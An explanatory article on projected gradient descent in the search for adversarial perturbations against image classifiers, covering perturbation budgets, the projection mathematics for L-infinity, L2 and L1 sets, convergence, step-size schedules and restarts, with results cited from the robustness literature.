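# Projected gradient descent in adversarial perturbation search: how projection works under budget and sparsity constraints

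## The search for an adversarial perturbation and the limits placed on it

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an optimisation method for problems whose solution must lie inside a given set. It takes a step along a gradient, moves the result to the nearest point of the set, and repeats. Its best-known use in machine learning is the search for adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that make a trained model give a wrong answer. Researchers run these searches to measure how easily a model fails and to train more robust models.

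Most of this work concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image x, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and returns a score for each possible class; the class with the highest score is its answer. A loss function L measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class, so a confident correct answer has a loss near zero and a confident mistake has a large one. After training has adjusted the network's weights to make the loss small, an attack keeps those weights fixed and changes the image to make the loss large.

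In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, for every network and every sample they studied, a misclassified image that people could hardly tell from the original. The size of the perturbation alone does not explain these errors. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified. Perturbations optimised against a particular network reduced its accuracy to 0% with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

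### The problem

Write δ for the perturbation, a list of numbers as long as x, which the attacker adds to x entry by entry. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every entry i.

Here ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of δ, and ε is the budget. The pixel range condition requires every value of x + δ to lie between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid image. The allowed set contains the perturbations that satisfy both the budget and the pixel range. Some papers flip the sign of the loss, so the attacker minimises it instead. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, does this under the same two conditions.

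An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct label to cause any misclassification. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss on one chosen wrong label, which is harder. The attacker cannot expect to find the true optimum in either case, because the loss of a deep network has many local maxima in δ. A failed attack therefore does not prove that no successful perturbation exists.

The problem also treats pixel values as continuous, whereas an ordinary image file stores each one as an integer from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, solve the continuous problem and then round. Rounding rarely matters when the budget is large, but their perturbations were small enough that rounding could undo some of the effect. When it did, they repaired the image by changing one pixel value at a time.

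### Four measures of size

Three of the four common measures of a perturbation's size are p-norms. A p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. Setting p = 1 gives L1, the sum of the absolute changes, and p = 2 gives L2, the Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest entry dominates, and the limit is L-infinity, the largest absolute change. The fourth measure, L0, is the number of nonzero entries. It is not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation doubles any norm but leaves L0 unchanged.

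In a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels, a concentrated perturbation might change one pixel by +0.3 and another by −0.4, while a spread-out one might change each of the 100 pixels by 0.05.

| Measure | Concentrated: 0.3 and −0.4 | Spread out: 0.05 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| L2 | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | √(100 × 0.0025) = 0.5 |
| L1 | 0.7 | 5 |
| L0 | 2 | 100 |

An L2 budget of 0.5 allows both the spread-out perturbation and the concentrated one. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows only the spread-out one, while an L0 budget of 10 pixels allows only the concentrated one. A classifier that is robust under one measure can therefore be fragile under another.

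*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues for L-infinity from the precision of the data. Digital images often have 8 bits per value and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, and a sensible classifier should not change its answer when every entry moves by less than that. Budgets in practice are often several times larger, so the argument supports the choice of L-infinity better than it supports the budgets used. A useful budget also has an upper limit, because an attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier can identify. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this point about an earlier evaluation at ε = 0.7.

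Under an L0 budget, the attacker can change only a few pixels but can change them completely. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, give failed pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator and dirt on a windshield as examples, and consider the L-infinity model, where every pixel shifts slightly, quite unrealistic by comparison. L0 fits failed pixels better than stickers, because a sticker covers one connected patch, while an L0 budget lets the attacker scatter the same number of pixels anywhere. L0 therefore overstates what a sticker can do unless the attacker faces a further limit on shape. Outside vision, L0 can be the natural budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, mention malware detection and language processing, where the attacker can alter only a limited number of input features.

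L2 and L1 have less obvious physical counterparts. L2 limits the total energy of the change and stays small when many pixels change slightly. L1 is the convex limit closest to L0 (a set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points). L1-limited perturbations are usually sparse, but they need not be. For example, an L1 budget of 5 allows the spread-out perturbation in the table, which changes every pixel. This also matters in practice. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) cites work in which a strong L1 attack fooled models with non-sparse perturbations that another L1 attack had missed.

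None of the four measures tracks human perception closely. Carlini and Wagner say as much and decline to pick a winner.

### Pixels and colour channels

For colour images, L0 can count either changed pixels or changed channel values. Each pixel holds three values, for red, green and blue, so a 32 by 32 image, the size used in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 channel values. Croce and Hein, like Zhong and Liu, count a pixel as changed if any of its three channels changes. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) let their attacks change each channel independently and count every changed value, up to 3,072. An older attack, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, also counts channels, so a pixel changed in all three counts as 3. Carlini and Wagner do not find counting channels meaningful, but they report results under both conventions for a fair comparison.

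Changing k entries changes at most k pixels, and changing k pixels changes at most 3k entries. A budget of k pixels therefore allows at least as much as a budget of k entries, and no more than a budget of 3k entries. Croce and colleagues call the two settings "not directly comparable". They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same random-search method under both conventions at k = 24 and recorded the robust error, the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. On a model trained to resist L1 perturbations, the error was 81.0% with 24 pixels and 38.3% with 24 entries. On a model trained against L2 perturbations, it was 85.7% and 63.4%. An L0 result is hard to interpret without its unit, because a reader who compares a paper that counts entries with one that counts pixels can mistake a difference in counting for a difference in robustness.

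### A fixed budget or the smallest perturbation

The problem so far fixes the budget and asks for the largest loss. One can also turn it round, requiring a misclassification and asking for the smallest δ that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to x + δ being misclassified and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

*AttackBench* calls the two kinds of attack fixed-budget and minimum-norm. PGD is a fixed-budget attack. Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm problem, measuring perturbation size by the L2 norm and targeting a chosen wrong class.

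A fixed-budget attack such as PGD reports whether it found an error within ε for each image, while a minimum-norm attack reports a distance for each image. Those distances can be used to calculate the success rate at any budget. Cinà and colleagues, for example, report the share of images for which their attack needed at most k changes. Drawing the same curve with PGD requires a separate run at each budget. But PGD uses all its computation at the chosen budget, which suits an evaluator concerned with one fixed threat.

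There is a separate choice about how to handle a condition once it is on the page. PGD treats the budget as a hard constraint: after every step it returns δ to the allowed set, so whatever it outputs is within budget. The minimum-norm problem resists this treatment, because "misclassified" is a yes-or-no condition with no useful gradient. Attackers usually replace it with a penalty, an extra term in the function they optimise. Carlini and Wagner minimise

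‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where f is a function that is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded, and c sets the exchange rate between a small change and a successful one. In their test on handwritten digits, attacks with c below 0.1 rarely succeeded; with c above 1 they always did, but with larger perturbations than necessary. The authors therefore search for a good c separately for each image, in one comparison with 20 rounds of bisection. The choice of f also matters, by about a factor of three in the quality of the result between the best and the worst of the seven they tried, and cross-entropy, the function most often suggested before them, did worst. Cinà and colleagues avoid tuning c by designing a loss that falls to zero once the image is misclassified, which leaves only the size term to reduce.

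A penalty does not guarantee that a perturbation stays within a given budget. Zhong and Liu note that two sparse attacks, SparseFool and GreedyFool, do not strictly limit the number of changed pixels, and that cutting their output down to a prescribed L0 budget afterwards drastically reduces their performance. An attack can also handle different conditions in different ways. Carlini and Wagner penalise failure but enforce the pixel range exactly, by writing each pixel of the perturbed image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimising over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays in range without a penalty or a projection.

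### From one gradient step to PGD

Szegedy and colleagues solved their penalised problem with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that was too slow for routine use in training. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step. Near x the loss is roughly linear, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If every entry of δ may be at most ε in absolute value, the best choice for each entry is to go the full distance in the direction of its gradient:

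δ = ε · sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method, which requires one gradient computation. It works because small changes to many inputs add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the perturbation shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight size. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, the method raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

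Deep networks are only roughly linear, so the linear approximation becomes less accurate as ε grows. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) took many small steps instead of one large one, computing a new gradient each time. Each step of their basic iterative method changes every pixel value by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, then clips it to within ε of its original value and inside the pixel range. On ImageNet photographs, the one-step method halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest ε tested, but raising ε further barely reduced accuracy until ε reached 32. The iterative method used finer perturbations and fooled the classifier more often.

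Mądry and colleagues recognised this procedure as projected gradient descent on the negative loss, which is why an attack that climbs has "descent" in its name. They wrote it for a general allowed set S:

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(g)),

with step size α and Π for the projection onto S, which for an L-infinity budget is the clipping that Kurakin and colleagues had used. They also started each run from a random point of the allowed set instead of from the original image. That let them test whether the search gets stuck. From 100,000 random starts around each of several images, the runs ended at many distinct local maxima, far apart from one another, whose losses were nevertheless nearly equal. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima than PGD. The evidence was experimental and came from L-infinity budgets on two small-image benchmarks. Croce and colleagues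 accept PGD as an accurate test for L-infinity and L2 and reject it for L0, whose discrete structure suits gradient steps badly.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. It is an upper bound on true robustness, and can be a loose one, because a better search may find more failures. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. With a perturbation budget of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. Evaluators therefore now often combine several attacks, as in AutoAttack, an ensemble that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020.

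Those were white-box attacks, which use the model's own gradients. A black-box attack has access only to the model's outputs, such as all the class scores or just the final label. One common substitute for gradients is to attack a different model and hope that the perturbation transfers. When Mądry and colleagues ran the 7-step PGD attack on an independently trained copy of their network and passed the results to the original, the original's robust accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 50.0% under the white-box attack. Perturbations from a copy with ordinary training hardly worked, leaving accuracy at 86.0%. White-box access is an advantage only if the attack can exploit the gradients. Under an L0 budget, random search using only the scores can beat gradient-based attacks.

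Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

minimise over θ the average, over training examples, of max L(θ, x + δ) for δ in S.

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In each round, the procedure perturbs a batch of images with PGD, computes the loss on them, and updates the weights to reduce it. Danskin's theorem justifies using the gradient at the worst-case δ, but it assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximiser. Neither assumption holds for these networks, so the method is justified instead by the steady fall in adversarial loss during training.

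Training with a weak inner attack can make a network look more robust than it is. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and fast-gradient-sign images and cut the error on fast-gradient-sign images from 89.4% to 17.9%, which measures resistance to the same attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that when the budget is large, a network can overfit to the narrow range of images this one-step method produces, and then has no robustness to PGD.

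Training against PGD with 7 attack steps takes eight gradient computations per weight update instead of one, and every attack step includes a projection for each image in the batch. A projection that takes a second per image may be tolerable in a one-off evaluation, but it is too slow for adversarial training on any realistic dataset.

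## The gradient step and the projection onto a convex set

Changing the budget in a PGD attack mostly means changing the projection. L-infinity and L2 budgets are the easy cases because their allowed sets are convex and their projections have short formulas.

### The algorithm

Let S be the allowed set, Π the projection onto it, η the step size and K the number of steps. The textbook method runs as follows.

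1. Start: choose δ₀ in S, either zero or a random point.
2. Gradient: compute g, the gradient of L(x + δ) with respect to δ, at the current δₜ.
3. Step: move uphill to u = δₜ + ηg. This point may lie outside S.
4. Projection: set δₜ₊₁ = Π(u), the point of S nearest to u.
5. Record: if L(x + δₜ₊₁) is the highest loss so far, store δₜ₊₁.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 K times, then return the stored perturbation.

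Line 5 is optional in the general method. *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jain and Kar, 2017) gives three choices of output: the last point, the average of all points, and the best point. Returning the last point takes the least computation, but it can oscillate near the optimum even on a convex problem. The average is safe only if the function is convex, which rules it out for neural networks and leaves the best point.

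An attacker should also check the predicted label at every step, because the point with the highest loss may still be classified correctly. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.30 and splits the rest equally among the other nine. Its prediction is right, and the cross-entropy is about 1.20. If it instead gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55, its prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only about 0.80.

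### Why a projection follows the step

It may look arbitrary to step out of the allowed set and then repair the damage. The two operations together solve a single problem, however. The linear approximation of the loss, now taken around δₜ, predicts a gain of g · (δ − δₜ). It gets worse with distance, so it makes sense to charge for distance while maximising that gain:

maximise g · (δ − δₜ) − ‖δ − δₜ‖² / (2η) over δ in S.

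Here ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. A large η makes distance cheap and allows a long step. Completing the square turns the objective into

(η/2)‖g‖² − ‖δ − (δₜ + ηg)‖² / (2η).

The first term does not depend on δ, so the best δ is the point of S closest in Euclidean distance to δₜ + ηg. This point is the projection of the gradient step onto S. Richtárik, Gruntkowska and Li (2026) present PGD in this form in *Broximal Gradient Descent* and use it as the starting point for their own method, which avoids projections.

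The projection uses Euclidean distance even when the budget is measured in another norm, because the distance comes from the penalty and the budget only determines S. The argument also holds for nonconvex S, as long as a nearest point exists.

### What convexity adds

A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points, so a disc is convex but its rim alone is not. The L-infinity budget defines a box and the L2 budget defines a ball, both of which are convex. The pixel range is another box, and the intersection of convex sets is convex, so the set remains convex when the pixel range is added to either budget.

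On a convex set the nearest point is unique. Suppose p and q were both nearest to some point z, at distance d. Their midpoint m lies in S, and

‖z − m‖² = d² − ‖p − q‖² / 4,

which is less than d² unless p and q coincide. The rim of a disc shows what can happen otherwise, because every point of the rim is equally near to the centre.

The nearest point also satisfies an angle condition. If p = Π(z), then for every q in S

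(q − p) · (z − p) ≤ 0.

Seen from p, the direction to z and the direction to any other point of S form an angle of at least 90 degrees. To prove it, move from p a small fraction λ of the way towards q. The new point is still in S, and its squared distance to z differs from that of p by

−2λ (q − p) · (z − p) + λ²‖q − p‖².

If (q − p) · (z − p) were positive, a small enough λ would make this difference negative, so p would not be the nearest point.

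From the angle condition it follows that projection never moves two points apart. Let z and w have projections p and q. Applying the condition once at p and once at q gives

(q − p) · (z − p) ≤ 0 and (p − q) · (w − q) ≤ 0.

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives ‖q − p‖² ≤ (q − p) · (w − z). The right side is at most ‖q − p‖‖w − z‖, so ‖q − p‖ ≤ ‖w − z‖. The projection therefore cannot enlarge errors in the gradient step. If w already lies in S, it is its own projection, so projecting z moves it no farther from any point of S. All of these properties can fail under an L0 budget, where the allowed set is not convex.

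### Convergence, and what is left of it for a neural network

Optimisation theory usually minimises, so write f for the negative of the loss. Suppose f is convex and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance between two points. If δ* is the best point of S and the step size is 1/β, then after K steps

f(δ_K) − f(δ*) ≤ β‖δ₀ − δ*‖² / (2K).

The error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of steps, so doubling the steps halves the bound. Richtárik and colleagues compare their own method against this classical rate.

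Without smoothness the rate drops to 1/√K, and Jain and Kar prove this slower rate in a way that shows what the projection contributes. Let G bound the length of the gradient. Convexity of f gives f(δₜ) − f(δ*) ≤ ∇f · (δₜ − δ*), and some algebra turns the right side into

(‖δₜ − δ*‖² − ‖u − δ*‖² + η²‖∇f‖²) / (2η),

where u is the point before projection. Since δ* lies in S, projecting u cannot take it farther from δ*, so the bound still holds with δₜ₊₁ in place of u. Now add up the K steps. The distances cancel in pairs, and the average error is at most ‖δ₀ − δ*‖²/(2ηK) + ηG²/2. Choosing η in proportion to 1/√K balances the two terms. If f is both smooth and strongly convex, so that it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic, the error falls geometrically instead.

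An attack on a neural network does not meet these conditions. For f to be convex, the loss would have to be concave in δ. Even with a linear classifier, the cross-entropy is convex in δ instead, so the attack climbs towards the edge of the allowed set and can end at different points on the edge depending on which wrong class it approaches. Mądry and colleagues saw something similar in deep networks. Along the line between two local maxima found by PGD, the loss was convex, highest at the ends and lower in the middle.

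Something does survive if the loss is smooth but otherwise arbitrary. Apply the angle condition with q = δₜ, which is allowed because δₜ lies in S. It gives

g · (δₜ₊₁ − δₜ) ≥ ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖² / η.

The linear model therefore predicts a gain whenever the point moves. Smoothness limits the error of that prediction to (β/2)‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖². With η at most 1/β, each step raises the true loss by at least ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖²/(2η). The loss cannot rise above its maximum on S, so the squared moves have a finite sum, and the smallest of K moves is at most

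√(2η(L_max − L₀) / K),

where L₀ is the loss at the start and L_max the highest loss on S.

A point where PGD no longer moves is a stationary point, meaning that no direction that stays within S raises the loss to first order. PGD on a smooth loss gets as close to such a point as desired. Lan, Li and Xu (2024), in *Projected gradient methods for nonconvex and stochastic smooth optimization*, analyse this setting for convex, bounded sets. They also give a variant that has the same guarantee but does not require β, which is useful because β is unknown for large networks.

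This guarantee is weak because a stationary point may be a poor local maximum, a saddle, or a plateau where the gradient is zero, and there is no bound on how far its loss lies below the maximum. Many networks do not even satisfy the smoothness assumption, because they use the ReLU unit, max(0, z), whose slope jumps at zero. Even for the most convenient allowed sets, then, only experiments can show whether PGD finds strong perturbations.

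### Clipping for L-infinity, rescaling for L2

Convexity makes the nearest point unique, and for these two budgets finding it also takes little computation, though convexity alone does not guarantee this.

Squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per entry, and the L-infinity budget limits every entry separately. The projection can therefore treat each entry on its own and move it to the nearest value between −ε and ε:

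δᵢ = max(−ε, min(uᵢ, ε)).

The pixel range adds the condition −xᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ 1 − xᵢ. Implementations commonly clip to the budget first and then to the pixel range. This gives the nearest point in the intersection of the two sets, although projecting onto one set and then another does not always do so. Both intervals contain zero because the unperturbed image is always allowed. If uᵢ is positive, the first clip therefore gives min(uᵢ, ε) and the second gives min(uᵢ, ε, 1 − xᵢ), the nearest value satisfying both conditions. Negative values work the same way at the lower limits.

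For example, a pixel of 0.98 under a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, can rise by at most 0.02 because the maximum pixel value is 1. Clipping to the budget reduces a proposed change of 0.05 to 0.031, and clipping to the valid pixel range then reduces it to 0.02. In the reverse order, the first clip gives 0.02 and the second leaves it unchanged.

For L2 alone, the projection shortens any perturbation that is too long and keeps its direction:

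δ = u · min(1, ε/‖u‖).

No point in the ball is closer to u than the rescaled point. By the triangle inequality, every point of length at most ε is at least ‖u‖ − ε away from u, and the rescaled point is exactly that far away.

This formula fails when pixel values must also stay within their range, because rescaling couples the entries. Suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.5, and the proposed change is u = (0.6, 0.6). Rescaling gives about (0.35, 0.35), and clipping to the pixel range then gives (0.10, 0.35). That perturbation is allowed, but its length is only 0.37, and the allowed point nearest to u is about (0.10, 0.49), which uses the whole budget. The correct projection divides all entries of u by one common factor, at least 1, and then clips them to the pixel range. A one-dimensional search finds the smallest factor that brings the clipped perturbation within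 budget, which is about 1.22 in this example.

This error matters less for L2 than for L1 because the usual L2 budgets are small. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give typical budgets of 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, and point out that the pixel range changes the allowed set most under L1.

### The steepest step in each norm

The length of the raw gradient varies with the image and the model, so a step size that suits one may be useless for another. Attacks usually fix the length of the step instead. Given a length α, they take the step s that gains most on the linear model:

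maximise g · s subject to ‖s‖ ≤ α,

measuring s in the same norm as the budget, as Croce and Hein set it out.

When the step s has L-infinity norm at most α, its product with the gradient, g · s, is largest for the sign step of Goodfellow and colleagues, with α in place of ε. When the limit is on the L2 norm, g · s is at most ‖g‖‖s‖, with equality only when s points along g, so the best step is the normalised gradient scaled by α, αg/‖g‖.

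The normalised step is a textbook gradient step with step size η = α/‖g‖. The sign step changes the direction of the step, so the convergence results above do not cover it. For example, if the gradient is (0.80, 0.01), the textbook step moves the first entry 80 times as far as the second, while the sign step moves both equally.

The sign step does, however, solve a closely related problem. Richtárik and colleagues replace the penalty on distance with a hard limit, maximising the linear model over the points of S within a fixed Euclidean distance of the current one. If we measure distance in L-infinity instead and S is a box, we can solve the problem separately for each entry. Each entry moves in the direction of its gradient's sign until it has gone a distance α or reached the end of its interval, which is what a sign step followed by clipping does. The usual L-infinity attack therefore maximises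 the linear model over the points it can reach in one step, although the convergence proofs of Richtárik and colleagues do not carry over to it.

If the best value of an entry lies strictly between its limits, a sign step of fixed length jumps back and forth across that value, while a raw gradient step shrinks as the slope flattens. This defect matters little if strong perturbations have most of their entries at the limits.

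Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Rethinking PGD Attack*. They attacked an adversarially trained model with ε = 8/255 and seven steps, and tuned the step size separately for each method. Their own method, the third in the table, adds up raw gradients in a hidden perturbation and clips only the copy that it feeds to the network.

| Update | Robust accuracy after step 1 | After step 3 | After step 7 | Pixel values at the limit after step 7 |
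|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, clipped | 65.5% | 46.7% | 43.2% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient, clipped | 58.7% | 46.7% | 44.5% | 59.1% |
| Raw gradient, hidden copy unclipped | 55.7% | 45.1% | 42.9% | 70.6% |

The raw gradient led at first and then fell behind. Some of its early lead may come from the starting point, since the sign method began at a random perturbation and the other two at zero. Yang and colleagues attribute the later reversal to clipping. Once an entry reaches its limit, clipping discards any amount by which the gradients had pushed it past that limit, so the method loses the magnitudes that the raw gradient was supposed to preserve. The unclipped copy keeps them, much as in dual averaging, where gradients accumulate without being confined to the set and the projection only determines where to compute the next one.

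Across 19 combinations of model and budget on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the sign step beat the clipped raw gradient 15 times, once by 4.9 percentage points. The unclipped gradient matched or beat the sign step every time, but never by more than about 1.2 points. The sign step is therefore a good default for short L-infinity attacks, but it isn't necessary. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, describes other replacements for the sign, including scaling the gradient directly, which made perturbations transfer better between models.

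### Step size

If the step length α is fixed, we can rule out some values of it with simple arithmetic. Under an L-infinity budget, an entry may have to move from −ε to ε. With α = ε/4, that takes eight steps, which leaves twelve of a 20-step attack for refinement. With α = ε/100, twenty steps cover only a fifth of ε. With α = 2ε, one step can cross the whole interval, so the attack explores widely but cannot settle on a value between −ε and ε.

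In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD with momentum (which carries over part of the previous move) for 1,000 iterations, using a different fixed step size in each run, from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss tended to level off below the best attainable value whatever the step size. A high iteration count is therefore poor evidence that an attack is strong, since most of the iterations may not increase the loss.

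Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε and halves it at fixed checkpoints if progress has stalled. Progress counts as stalled if fewer than 75% of the iterations since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at that checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving the step, Auto-PGD returns to the best point found so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 22 and the next at 41, and the gaps then narrow to about six iterations. The search therefore covers the allowed set broadly at first and later refines the best candidate.

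Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The exceptions were mainly models whose gradients are misleading or vanish, where the largest fixed step worked best. The average gain was modest, with Auto-PGD reducing robust accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the strongest single fixed-step version.

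Changing the loss function made a larger difference. The same fixed-step version reached 50.47% with a loss that Croce and Hein designed. This loss is the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one, divided by the spread of the top scores, so multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect. Cross-entropy lacks this property. When a classifier is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy is close to zero, and limited numerical precision can round it to exactly zero. A sign step scales a tiny gradient up to full length but cannot use a zero gradient, whatever the step size or projection. On one CIFAR-10 defence, nearly every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant, which leaves its decisions unchanged, gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

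### Random starts and restarts

Because the loss has many local maxima, the result can depend on where the search begins. For an L-infinity budget, the usual random start draws each entry of the perturbation uniformly between −ε and ε and clips the perturbed image to the pixel range. A restart repeats the attack from a new random point, and the evaluator counts an image as robust only if every run fails. If a single run would fool the model on a given image with probability 10%, at least one of ten independent runs would fool it with probability of about 65%.

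Restarts help more when the final loss varies more between runs. In the 100,000-start experiment the final losses hardly differed, but Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that there may be isolated maxima with much higher loss that gradient methods seldom find.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded PGD runs step by step on small convolutional networks for Fashion-MNIST, which contains 28 by 28 greyscale images of clothing. Each run used a random start, 20 steps and α = 0.25ε. The average loss rose at first and levelled off before the last step for an ordinary network and two adversarially trained ones. This fits the arithmetic above. Durgule used three restarts to measure robust accuracy but did not vary their number or the step size, so the results do not show whether other settings would have found more errors.

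Durgule also warns that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness. The two adversarially trained networks ended with average losses of 0.39 and 0.44, but their robust accuracies were 8.4% and 68.2%. However, the losses come from attacks at ε = 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the robust accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, so the similar loss curves are unsurprising.

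At the start of the attack, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the network trained at ε = 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. On the second network, one step of a quarter of the budget changed the gradient's direction so much that an attack taking a single large step would miss much of what PGD can find.

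An attack can also vary its runs by changing the target class. AutoAttack, the ensemble that Croce and Hein built around Auto-PGD, runs its cross-entropy attack once, without random restarts, and then runs a separate attack toward each of nine wrong classes. These targeted runs maximize different losses, so they can reach different parts of the allowed set even from the same starting point.

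## Projection when the total change is limited: the L1 budget and the pixel range

The L1 budget also defines a convex set, but neither clipping each entry separately nor rescaling the whole perturbation gives the nearest point in it. The correct projection takes little compute, even with the pixel range included, but several L1 attacks used an approximation that made them weaker.

### Soft thresholding

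Leave the pixel range aside for now. Let u be the proposed perturbation and aᵢ = |uᵢ| the size of each entry. If the sizes sum to at most ε, u is already allowed. Otherwise the projection has to shrink some of them. It never flips a sign, because setting a flipped entry to zero would bring the point closer to u and also free some budget. It remains to choose new sizes wᵢ ≥ 0 that

minimise ½ Σ (aᵢ − wᵢ)² subject to Σ wᵢ ≤ ε.

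Call aᵢ − wᵢ the shortfall of entry i. Moving a small amount t of budget from entry i to entry j changes the objective by

t · [(aᵢ − wᵢ) − (aⱼ − wⱼ)] + t².

If entry j has the larger shortfall, a small enough t makes this negative, so the move is an improvement. At the optimum no such move can exist, which means that all nonzero entries have the same shortfall λ. An entry at zero has no budget to give away, so its shortfall aᵢ can be anything up to λ. Both cases fit one formula:

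δᵢ = sign(uᵢ) · max(aᵢ − λ, 0).

This is soft thresholding, which moves every entry toward zero by the same amount and sets to zero those that would otherwise change sign. Rescaling for L2, by contrast, never turns a nonzero entry into zero. L1 attacks often produce sparse perturbations because of this thresholding, and some methods use L1 as a substitute for an L0 budget.

The threshold λ must make the new sizes sum to ε, and sorting finds it. Put the sizes in decreasing order, a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ …, and suppose that the m largest stay nonzero. Then

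λ = (a₁ + … + aₘ − ε) / m,

and the right m is the largest one for which aₘ still exceeds this λ. Take u = (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) and ε = 0.4. Keeping one entry gives λ = 0.1, keeping two gives 0.2, and keeping three gives about 0.17. The third size, 0.1, is smaller than 0.17, so m = 2 and the projection is (0.3, −0.1, 0).

Sorting d numbers takes on the order of d log d operations, and the remaining work grows only in proportion to d. Croce and Hein credit this bound to *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions* (2008), by Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

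### The exact projection with the pixel range

The usual L1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so no entry can change by more than 1, even though the budget alone would allow a single entry to change by 12. An attack must therefore change at least 12 entries to use the whole budget, and usually more, because most entries start between 0 and 1 rather than at either end.

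Let γᵢ be the room that entry i has in the direction of uᵢ, which is 1 − xᵢ if uᵢ is positive and xᵢ if it is negative. The new sizes must now satisfy wᵢ ≤ γᵢ. The exchange argument still works, with one more case: an entry that has reached γᵢ cannot take more budget, so its shortfall may be larger than λ. The projection becomes

δᵢ = sign(uᵢ) · max(0, min(aᵢ − λ, γᵢ)).

This is a soft threshold followed by a clip, but λ must now make the sizes sum to ε after the clip. Croce and Hein's procedure in *Mind the Box* amounts to the following.

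1. Compute aᵢ and γᵢ for every entry.
2. If Σ min(aᵢ, γᵢ) ≤ ε, use λ = 0. The projection is then plain clipping.
3. Otherwise, sort the 2d values aᵢ and aᵢ − γᵢ. As λ grows, entry i starts to shrink at aᵢ − γᵢ and reaches zero at aᵢ.
4. Raise λ from zero through the sorted values while tracking the sum of the sizes. Between two neighbouring values the sum falls along a straight line, at a rate equal to the number of entries that are strictly between zero and their limits.
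5. Stop at the interval in which the sum reaches ε, and solve for λ there.

Sorting 2d values instead of d still takes time on the order of d log d. A CIFAR-10 image requires sorting 6,144 numbers, which takes little computation compared with a pass through the network. In Croce and Hein's timings, 100 iterations on 1,000 images took 27 seconds with their attack, which uses the exact projection at every step, and about 25 seconds with SLIDE, an older L1 attack.

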